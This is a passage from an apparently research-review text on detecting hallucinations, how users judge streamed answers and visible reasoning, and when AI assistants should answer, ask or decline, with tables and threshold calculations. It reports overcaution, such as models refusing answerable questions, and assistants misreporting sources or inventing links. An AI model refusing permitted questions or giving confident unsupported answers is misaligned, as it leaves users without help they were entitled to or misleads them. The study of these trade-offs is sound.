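The harm from false alarms also depends on how the system responds to them. It could pause the display, compare the flagged entity with the retrieved passages, and continue if they support it. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a sound answer with 30 entities would pause 0.6 times on average, and users would lose the answer only if this slower check also found no support. The system would still miss every invented entity that the detector did not flag.

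### How quickly an alarm can come

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much unsupported text gets out before a detector raises the alarm, which the detector's accuracy over all tokens does not show. The paper uses quickest change detection, a branch of statistics long applied in factory quality control. In this kind of problem, a series of measurements follows one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to detect the change quickly without many false alarms.

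The standard method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Let X_t be the measurements for token t, p₀(X_t) their probability density in supported text, and p₁(X_t) their density in unsupported text. The total starts at zero and changes with each token:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[p₁(X_t) / p₀(X_t)]).

The alarm sounds when the running total S_t reaches a threshold h. Tokens that look more typical of unsupported text raise S_t, and other tokens lower it. S_t cannot fall below zero, so a long stretch of good text does not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

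Suppose three supported tokens contribute −0.6, +0.8 and −0.5, and three unsupported tokens then contribute +1.2, +0.9 and +1.5. The total goes 0, 0.8, 0.3, 1.5, 2.4, 3.9. With h = 3, the alarm goes off at the third unsupported token. With h = 1, it would go off at the first, but a single odd token worth +1 in supported text could also trigger it.

Theory limits how good this trade-off can be. Let γ be the average number of supported tokens between false alarms, and D the average evidence that each unsupported token provides, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. When false alarms are rare, the average delay cannot be much less than

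ln γ / D.

Itkin estimated D at about 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. With one per 10,000, it is about 2.6, so in theory a developer could reduce false alarms a hundredfold by adding about 1.3 tokens of delay.

Real detectors came nowhere near this limit. Itkin tested them on 2,700 replies from RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which people marked the unsupported passages, and 943 of the replies had at least one. The detectors used 33 measurements per token, including the probabilities the writing model gave its words and scores for whether one text supports another. These are the results at one false alarm per 100 supported tokens:

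| Detector | Average delay when it caught the passage | Replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees scoring each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Network that reads tokens in order | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| The same network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also missed the most. Itkin writes that every detector caught less than a third, but the decision trees caught 40%. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the reply raises the average delay to 56–66 tokens, in replies of about 120 tokens.

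Unsupported passages in this collection last about 11 tokens on average. A typical one has ended by the time the fastest detector flags it. A display would have to lag about a sentence behind the model to withhold such a passage, which is little better than checking each sentence before showing it.

The false-alarm rate in this test was also too high for a system that stops answers. If each token has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a supported reply of 120 tokens has a 70% chance of at least one. Itkin notes that keeping false alarms to 1% of replies would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. Even at the looser 1% rate per token, the detectors caught only a minority of the errors.

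The weakness is mostly in the scores. The network's score captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of evidence per token. Recalibrating it or adding a measure of whether repeated answers agreed hardly helped. Itkin suggests using signals from inside the model, as Obeso and colleagues do.

### Raising the alarm during the reasoning

If the interface doesn't show the reasoning trace, a hallucination alarm during the trace could let the assistant decline before the user sees any of the answer. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that could raise such an alarm.

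It gives each sentence of the trace two scores. The step score estimates whether that sentence introduces something wrong or unsupported. The prefix score estimates whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong by that point. Later sentences may correct an earlier mistake, so the prefix score must be able to fall again.

The step score and the prefix score both come from probes that read the model's activations, averaged over the sentence. The average gives the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first, because later tokens reflect more of the sentence. The prefix probe also receives the step score as input. Training penalizes this probe for keeping its score low when the step score is high, and puts extra weight on being right at the end of the trace.

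Lu and colleagues used about 8,200 traces from three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering multi-step questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the sentences after being told whether the final answer was correct. Human reviewers agreed with over 96% of the labels in a sample.

The step scores separated faulty sentences from sound ones well, at 0.87 to 0.93. The prefix score at the end of the trace predicted wrong final answers less consistently. "Always predicting wrong" in the table is the accuracy of a detector that calls every answer wrong.

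| Model | Separation of right and wrong answers | Accuracy | Always predicting wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 78.0% | about 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 76.1% | about 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.92 | 87.5% | about 48% |

Llama's 78% accuracy is thus only slightly better than what rejecting every answer would achieve. The result is much stronger for the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained specifically to reason.

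An early alarm would save the most computing time, but early errors are the hardest to detect. In the first third of Llama's traces, the step probe caught only 31–34% of the faulty sentences, compared with over 80% in the last third. Stopping at the first alarm would also cut off some traces in which the model later corrects its error. In the traces that Lu and colleagues examined closely, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several sound sentences.

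It makes more sense to decide whether to show an answer after the trace ends, using the last prefix score. This adds almost no delay, since the model has to finish reasoning anyway. The assistant would still need to check the evidence, because the labels show whether an answer was correct, not whether retrieved documents supported it. Lu and colleagues tested only detection, so they did not measure how many correct answers an assistant would withhold if it declined based on this score.

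## How users judge streamed answers, visible reasoning and refusals

An assistant that holds back its answer for checking may then show it all at once, which can change how users judge the same words. The clearest evidence comes from compar:IA, a public website of the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors ask two anonymous language models a question, read the answers side by side and can vote for the better one. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used a cost-saving feature of the site as an experiment.

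From March 2026, the site stored recent answers. If a model had already answered the same question, the software randomly chose whether to stream a new answer from the model or replay a stored one. The developers wanted replays to look like ordinary streaming, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

Visitors preferred the answers they had watched appear. Excluding ties, replays won 22% of 474 comparisons with fresh answers. Among answers to the same question, being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 34).

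Replays repeat earlier answers word for word, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng could also compare votes on the same text when it was streamed and when it was shown at once. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of the time when streamed and 29% when shown at once. When a text appeared at once, voters were also 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

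The effect may be smaller in an ordinary assistant, which shows one answer at a time. Visitors could also give a single answer a thumbs-up, and when both answers were fresh, 5.6% of answers received one. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer, but only 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay, so much of the penalty came from the contrast with text still appearing beside it. The questions were also unusual, because only repeated ones could trigger a replay, and many were as simple as asking for the capital of France.

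Unlike these replays, a buffered answer appears after a wait, and the arena did not test that combination. A developer could avoid the likely penalty by releasing the checked text at a readable pace, but this would lengthen the wait.

### Visible effort or easier reading

One explanation is the labor illusion, which Ryan Buell and Michael Norton described in 2011. In their experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, people who waited while the site showed its work, such as by listing the airlines it was searching, valued the service more than people who got identical results at once. Changing how many sites the service actually searched made no difference. By the same logic, users would see streamed text as a sign of work and take a block of text that appears at once for a stock reply.

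The rival explanation is that text is easier to follow as it unfolds, whereas readers may skim a block that appears all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment with AI writing tools in which people rated text highest in quality and most comfortable to read when it appeared slightly faster than average reading speed. The effect on quality ratings was small.

The arena data fit both explanations, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose an experiment to tell them apart. Some readers would see an answer unfold at a readable pace, while others would see most of the same answer appear in a final burst. Half the readers would also learn that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If the advantage of unfolding text shrinks in that half, readers were giving credit for effort, and streaming only makes the answer seem better. If the advantage persists, the unfolding text is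 probably easier to read, which would mean streaming helps the reader.

### What a longer wait costs

Both explanations predict that users won't rate an answer higher because it streams more slowly. Slow answers are often long or difficult, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng used delays caused by busy servers to isolate the effect of time. When both answers streamed, doubling the time an answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, a range that includes no effect.

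Slow answers reduced follow-up questions. Across 324,029 conversations, 23.1% of visitors asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were one to two minutes. In WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, slower replies also made users less likely to continue. Some of these users may have stopped because they had what they needed, not because they were dissatisfied.

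A delay before the first word can slightly raise users' ratings of a reply. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest streamed at a fixed speed. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the replies more useful at 9 seconds than at 2 (6.44 against 6.19). Trust and the number of prompts did not change detectably.

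Drupal's developers rejected buffering partly because visitors would notice the delay. The two studies' results suggest that users would hardly mind a check lasting a few seconds if the answer then streamed normally, but neither study included such a check.

### Trust in visible reasoning

Showing text labeled as thinking can improve impressions of an assistant even if the text contains no reasoning. In Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues' *Watching AI Think* (2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Before replying, the chatbot showed one group a statement about being supportive and another a statement about relying on expert knowledge. A third group saw no thinking text.

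The supportive statements raised ratings of warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7. The expert statements raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Ratings of competence and the desire to use the chatbot again did not change significantly. The statements stayed on screen for five seconds, and the third group had no such pause, so part of the effect may come from the wait. Cox and colleagues measured only impressions, not whether anyone made a better decision.

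Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured the decisions of 752 participants acting as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. They were paid a small amount for each correct decision. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the model both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three, and knew that the model lacked it.

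| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, same information | Agreement when participants knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen, Gao and Liang found that participants relied less on the model once they knew more than it did, but those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less. The length of the reasoning hardly mattered. The researchers conclude that visible reasoning crowds out what people know. The smaller accuracy gains among participants who saw the reasoning somewhat overstate this effect, because seeing it had already raised their accuracy slightly in the first 20 rounds, when following the model was usually wise.

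The experiment resembles the case of the *Minecraft* player who owns copper horse armor and reads that it doesn't exist. The player has information the assistant lacks. A visible trace might make the player a little less willing to overrule the assistant, although most people would presumably trust what they see in their inventory.

### Whether reasoning helps users spot wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow an argument but not easily check the result. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

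| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The raw trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments. With about 200 judgments per group, a difference of less than roughly 10 points in correct judgments could be due to chance. None of the four displays was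 clearly better than showing the answer alone.

Participants were right less often when they rated a raw trace as helpful (55.8% of the time) than when they rated it as unhelpful (66.7%). They also accepted more of the answers when they rated the trace as helpful, 86.7% compared with 35.6%.

Explanations helped more in a study in *LLM4Trust* (2026). Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Visible reasoning can therefore improve decisions on some tasks, but the study is too small to establish which ones.

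### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Users who read a model's reasoning may still miss errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario, and a model's reasoning and verdict, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

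| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as readers of sound reasoning did. Some may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state. But the result is worrying for summaries of reasoning traces, which can omit a remark that information is missing. Asking about errors also prompted people to look for them, so users in ordinary conversations may notice even fewer.

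Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. Confident wording made readers less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of cases with confident wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"). Trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed. These percentages appear to include the sound reasoning, because their average is close to the average over all four kinds of reasoning, so the drop includes fewer false alarms as well as fewer real detections.

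### Whether citations help

Citations let users check an answer against something other than the model's own account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a large preregistered experiment, tested clickable sources together with explanations. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

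Citations can also create undeserved trust. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which people asked ChatGPT their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received valid citations, and others received links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews experiments on trust and reports that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, though trust typically falls once they check the references and find them wrong.

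The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A citation can raise users' trust just by being there, but it can help them catch a wrong answer only if they open it and the source is informative.

In many conversations, the assistant gives users no link to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 368,644 replies from real conversations that made a checkable claim or recommendation. About 32% invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The real gap is smaller, because the detector for appeals to authority often made mistakes and the published records had lost some of the links.

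### Reactions to hedges and refusals

People are less satisfied with a refusal than with an answer they suspect is wrong. In Nahar, Lee and colleagues' *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), 599 people each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies that appeared as if someone were typing them. One group received nine right and nine wrong answers. In the other groups, two or four replies were refusals, and the rest were half right and half wrong. Some of these groups saw refusals with no reason given, and others saw refusals that briefly cited either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

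Participants rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, but they were still more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Average satisfaction in the group without refusals was 3.38, which implies about 3.0 for wrong answers and 3.8 for right ones. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised this to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.41 when there were four, which was not a significant increase.

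Nahar and colleagues warn that if the people who rate replies during post-training have the same preferences, their ratings will teach a model to guess. This would add to the pressure from benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

Refusals did not significantly change the assistant's overall rating, which combined warmth, competence, trust, usefulness and the intention to use the system again. They also did not make people less satisfied with the other replies. Two explained refusals among 18 replies should by themselves lower average satisfaction from 3.38 to about 3.22, and the actual average was 3.21. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher than the assistants that did.

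Participants rated the refusing assistants' answers as no more accurate than those of the assistant that always answered. They were right, because half of the answers were wrong in every group, but Nahar and colleagues interpret the ratings as a failure to recognize caution. All the questions also had known answers, so every refusal was unnecessary. Users might rate an assistant's answers as more accurate if it declined mainly when it would have been wrong, but this experiment could not test that.

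Biswas and Lin examined how users responded to assistants' replies in real conversations. Users' odds of asking for evidence or confirmation, rather than simply carrying on, were 1.83 times as high after a refusal as after other replies. Their odds of disputing the reply were 2.09 times as high, rising to 2.93 times in conversations that began as a search for information. The data include safety refusals. They cover only conversations that continued, so they don't measure how many users gave up.

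Hedges had weaker effects. After replies that expressed uncertainty, users' odds of checking were 1.10 times as high and their odds of disputing were 1.04 times as high. In technical conversations, users checked slightly more often and disputed less often after such replies. Nahar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. Lower reliance helps only when the model is wrong. In research on older AI systems that Palod and colleagues review, displaying confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but did not make their decisions more accurate.

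### What users do with an answer they should not have received

Satisfaction ratings do not capture the harm from an invented answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and let them answer or say they didn't know. With the advice available, they almost never said they didn't know, even if they had not asked for the advice. They answered more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people more careful, but they still said they didn't know far less often than people without AI.

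An assistant that declined would presumably have left more of these people aware that they didn't know. But Marcoccia and colleagues compared wrong advice with no AI at all, and a refusal might have a different effect from either. Nahar and colleagues included refusals but asked only for ratings, so their experiment does not show whether refusals led to better decisions. They also asked whether people intended to use the assistant again, but these studies did not test whether people actually return after a refusal.

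None of these experiments varied both whether users saw the reasoning and whether the assistant declined. Park and colleagues varied the confidence of the visible reasoning, but the model always gave a verdict. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on reasoning steps with marking it on single words, and found that this choice affected how people relied on answers and verified them.

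The effect of showing the reasoning behind a refusal can therefore only be inferred, and the evidence points both ways. If the labor illusion applies here, showing users a thorough search could make the refusal more acceptable. But the reasoning may also contain the guess that the assistant decided not to give, and users might take that guess as the answer.

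## Balancing refusals against helpfulness

Some refusals are more useful than others. When Gemma 4 31B declined the question about copper horse armor, it named the kinds of horse armor its text listed, so a player who owns the copper kind can work out that the wiki is out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less helpful when it declined the question about cave spiders, because it added only that it would need to know which mobs scare cave spiders, which repeats the question.

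The basic threshold rule treats both refusals as worth nothing. Suppose instead that a refusal is worth r to the user, on the scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c. Answering is then better when p − c(1 − p) > r, which gives

p > (c + r) / (1 + c).

With c = 3, the threshold is 0.75 if the value of a refusal, r, is 0, and 0.80 if r is 0.2. A refusal can also have a negative value because it wastes the user's time. If r is −0.2, the threshold falls to 0.70.

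r should be an average over all the refusals an assistant gives, including false ones. When the assistant correctly identifies a gap in its evidence, it saves the user a search, but a false refusal may send the user looking for something the assistant already had.

### Choosing a point on the risk-coverage curve

In this invented example, a developer sorts 500 test questions by an assistant's confidence and divides them into five groups of 100 to plot the assistant's risk-coverage curve.

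| Group | Right answers in the group | Coverage if the assistant answers down to here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 98 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Second | 92 | 40% | 5.0% |
| Third | 85 | 60% | 8.3% |
| Fourth | 60 | 80% | 16.3% |
| Least confident | 30 | 100% | 27.0% |

The same curve suits three different tools, each with its own stopping point:

- **Medical tool:** If a wrong answer costs 19 times what a right one is worth, and a refusal that sends the user to a pharmacist is worth 0.2, the threshold is 19.2/20, or 0.96. The tool should answer only the first group.
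- **Customer-service tool:** With c = 3, and a refusal worth 0.2 because it passes the customer to a person, the threshold is 0.80. The tool should answer the first three groups.
- **Brainstorming tool:** A bad idea costs the user a few seconds. With c = 0.25 and r = 0, the threshold is 0.20, so the tool should answer everything.

These values are guesses, and they vary within each tool. A weak product name from a brainstorming tool does little harm, but a false statement that nobody has registered the name could be expensive. A medical tool's refusal is worth much less at night, when the user can't reach anyone else. At r = −1.5, the medical threshold falls to 0.875, and the tool should answer the second group too.

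Setting a maximum error rate can give a worse result than setting a threshold. Selective risk is an average, so very reliable answers can offset poor ones. With a 10% error limit, the customer-service tool could answer about 16 questions from the fourth group, even though each answer would have only a 60% chance of being right, well below the 80% that makes answering worthwhile.

### A bold model and a cautious one on 1,000 questions

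Many developers can't adjust a threshold and have to choose between finished models. Thakur and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Trust-Align 7B, the version fine-tuned to decline, illustrate this choice. The counts below cover all 1,000 *DECLINECRAFT* questions. A partly correct answer counts as half right and half wrong, and a premise denial counts as wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
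|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 405 | 394 | 201 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 172 | 158 | 670 |

Qwen gives about 234 more right answers than Trust-Align and about 235 more wrong ones. If refusals neither help nor harm, Trust-Align is therefore better when a wrong answer does at least about as much harm as a right one does good.

But a developer could also have the assistant decline every question, or not offer it at all. Either choice scores zero. Trust-Align scores 172 − 158c, which is below zero once c exceeds about 1.08. At c = 3, Trust-Align scores about −303 and Qwen about −776, so neither is fit for use.

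The best choice also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. This table keeps each model's rates fixed and changes the mix.

| Share of unanswerable questions | Qwen is best | Trust-Align is best | Declining everything is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | c below 1.36 | never | c above 1.36 |
| 30% | c below 0.99 | c from 0.99 to 1.08 | c above 1.08 |
| 50% | c below 0.64 | c from 0.64 to 0.86 | c above 0.86 |
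| 70% | c below 0.35 | c from 0.35 to 0.58 | c above 0.58 |

When 30% of questions are unanswerable, the range of c over which Trust-Align is the best choice is too narrow to be reliable, given the uncertainty in the measured rates. Its caution clearly helps only when at least half the questions are unanswerable and mistakes carry a fairly small penalty. If each refusal is worth r, the same table applies with (c + r)/(1 − r) in place of c. For example, c = 0.7 and r = 0.2 give 1.125, which changes the best choice at 30% unanswerable questions from Qwen to declining everything.

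Trust-Align's weakness is partly that its answers are less accurate than Qwen's. Qwen scored 52.4% on the 401 answerable questions that Trust-Align declined, which implies about 65% on the ones that Trust-Align answered, where Trust-Align scored 57.4%. A developer could use Trust-Align to decide whether to answer and Qwen to write the answer, though nobody has tested this combination. It would give about 195 right answers and at most 135 wrong ones, and at the original mix it would be the best of these options for c between about 0.8 and 1.4.

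A stronger model helps more. With reasoning off, Gemma 4 31B would answer 487 questions correctly and 233 incorrectly, and decline 280. It beats both smaller models at every c for which answering is worthwhile, which for Gemma means up to about 2.1. It also had the highest correct abstention rate among the configurations that attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions.

### Scores that combine both kinds of question

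A single score makes models easier to rank, but it obscures how heavily its weights penalize an error. UAEval4RAG, a test framework that Peng and colleagues published in 2025, scores answerable and unanswerable requests jointly. Its six categories of unanswerable request include questions about news more recent than the database. According to Khoeurn and colleagues, the framework shows that a RAG system's components affect the trade-off between performance on the two kinds of request.

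The *Minecraft* results show how much such weights matter. A simple joint score could be a weighted average of accuracy on answerable questions and the correct abstention rate. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-7B and Trust-Align 7B are nearly tied, at 57.5 and 57.1. Qwen2.5-7B leads 57.6 to 44.1 if accuracy gets 70% of the weight, but Trust-Align 7B leads 70.1 to 57.3 if abstention does. Developers should therefore ask for both rates and apply weights that fit their service.

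Thakur and colleagues also report a combined score, which they call balanced F1. Let A be the share of answerable questions that a model attempts and B the share of unanswerable ones that it fails to decline. Their formula simplifies to

2A / (1 + A + B).

This gives Qwen 80 out of 100 and Trust-Align 56. A model that never declined would score 67, more than Trust-Align. The score includes credit for attempting an answerable question even when the answer is wrong, so a high score doesn't mean a model is accurate enough to use.

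### Clarifying questions

An assistant can often do better than answering or refusing by asking for a missing fact. In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a legal assistant, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The assistant finds the right clause and replies that yes, employees are entitled to it after two years of continuous service. The user has worked there for fourteen months. The reply is faithful to the document, but the "yes" depends on the user's length of service, which the assistant never asked about.

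Baidya's system should answer if nothing is missing, ask for the missing facts if the user could supply them, and abstain if no reply from the user would help. It measures how incomplete a question is by dividing the number of missing facts by the total number of known and missing facts. For the dog owner's question, the drug and the dose per kilogram are known and the weight is missing, so the measure is 1/3. This treats all facts as equally important, although the dose can't be calculated without the weight.

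Baidya describes the choice as maximizing expected value but does not put numbers on it. Suppose a clarifying question costs the user k in time and effort, the user can supply the missing fact with probability s, and the answer that follows is worth v on average. Asking is then worth

s·v + (1 − s)·r − k.

Suppose asking for the dog's weight has a 0.9 chance of getting it (s), refusing is worth 0.2 (r) and asking subtracts 0.1 (k). If knowing the weight makes the answer 95% likely to be right and a wrong answer subtracts 3 (c), answering is worth v = 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.64, compared with 0.2 for refusing. For the question of which stock will perform best in 2030, s is zero, so asking is worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the assistant should decline at once.

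Baidya fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 9,000 examples to teach it to choose the right action, then tested it on 5,218 questions.

| | Standard RAG | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 over the three actions | 26.7% | 55.6% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 13.3% | 58.1% |
| Hallucination rate | 42.7% | 33.8% |

F1 combines how many cases of each kind the model identifies with how often it is correct when it chooses that action. The training helped a lot, but the model still failed to decline more than four in ten of the questions it should have declined.

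Baidya also tested more elaborate RAG systems without special training. The version with better search, reranking and self-checks had a hallucination rate of 51.7%, higher than standard RAG's. Extra search steps similarly lowered abstention in the *Minecraft* study. All three untrained systems chose the right action 34–38% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among three actions.

Baidya concludes from this that only training can teach a model when to decline. That claim is too general for the evidence, which comes from three designs. Li and Gu's two-sentence instruction also made Qwen3-4B decline far more often without any training.

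One of the warning signals in *PassiveQA* may also be unreliable, because it scores conflict among passages by how different their embeddings are. If the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, a passage that names him and another that gives his birth year may score as conflicting, even though together they answer it. Two passages that give different birth years for him would have almost identical embeddings, so the signal could miss the contradiction.

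### Partial answers, labeled knowledge and pointers

A partial answer can give the user everything the evidence supports without going beyond it, and it often saves them from having to reply to a clarifying question. The legal assistant could have said that employees qualify after two years of continuous service, which would let the user see that fourteen months is too short. For the payphone problem, an assistant can say that the last 20 minutes of the call cost $4.00 and that the price of the first 16 minutes is missing.

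In other cases, the model has relevant information that its documents don't contain. It can offer this as background if it clearly separates the background from the sourced part. For example, if it writes "The manual doesn't cover this model, but in general these pumps need new seals every year," the user can see that the second half needs checking. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the user find the unsourced claim, because it applies equally to every sentence.

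A refusal can also point to a better source. For the copper horse armor, the assistant could give the date of its wiki and suggest the current page. Telling the assistant that the game may contain items newer than its wiki might also keep it from denying a question's premise. Thakur and colleagues did not tell their models this, and they list it as something still to test.

Pointers to other sources help only if those sources exist. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, describes a ChatGPT answer that linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor the policy exists. An assistant should therefore offer only links that its search has returned, or name a kind of source, such as a vet or the manufacturer.

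### When a hedge is an answer with a disclaimer

Partial answers are hard to grade because they look like a common way of avoiding a refusal. Khoeurn and colleagues put both in their hedge category, which covers responses that admit the evidence cannot answer the question and then give related or speculative information.

When an assistant's sources don't answer a question, it should still share related facts they support, but it shouldn't guess at the answer. Suppose a user asks for a region's unemployment rate in 2023, and the reports stop at 2022. "The reports don't give 2023; the rate in 2022 was 4.1%" is a useful partial answer. "The reports don't give 2023, but it was probably about 4%" is a guess. One way to check a response is to remove the disclaimer. If the rest still answers the original question and no source supports it, the assistant has guessed.

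By this test, Qwen3-4B's answer of $750 for physical therapy is unsupported. It would have passed if it had said "$125 for each hour" without giving a total.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, scores AI assistants' replies about false claims in its *AI False Claims Monitor*. A reply counts as misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a caveat urging caution, and as a non-response if the assistant says it lacks the context to judge.

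The five-agent system that Khoeurn and colleagues built usually hedged instead of declining. On answerable questions, graders who saw only the final answers rated its answers 0.226 points more complete than the plain RAG system's, on a scale from 0 to 2, but not reliably more correct. Two simpler versions without planning, selection or checking gave answers that were about as complete, and the full system needed at least 3.4 times as many model calls as they did. A developer who wants more complete answers can therefore probably get them with fewer model calls than the full system needs.

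### How often deployed assistants decline

Public assistants rarely decline news questions. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

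In a test reported by Columbia Journalism Review, AI tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined. Only Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Since ChatGPT gave at most 66 right answers, declining every question would have been better if a wrong answer did more than half as much harm as a right answer did good. The tools tested are now far out of date, so the results are mainly useful as history.

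The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study with the BBC, covered more ordinary questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round.

Journalists graded 2,709 of the answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, including poor sourcing in 31% (such as claims that the cited source doesn't support) and inaccuracy in 20%. In the BBC's own part of the study, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, so answers improved while refusals became rarer. The refusal rates are harder to compare, because the 3% comes from one broadcaster and the 0.5% from all 22.

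Declining would have fixed only some of these problems. ChatGPT misreported evidence it already had when it told one Finnish broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although the source it cited correctly named Leo XIV. Perplexity found nothing in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. The evidence showed only that Perplexity had found no mention of a salute, so this is the same mistake as denying that copper horse armor exists. The EBU guide lists both refusing legitimate questions and sounding too confident as faults to correct.

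EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

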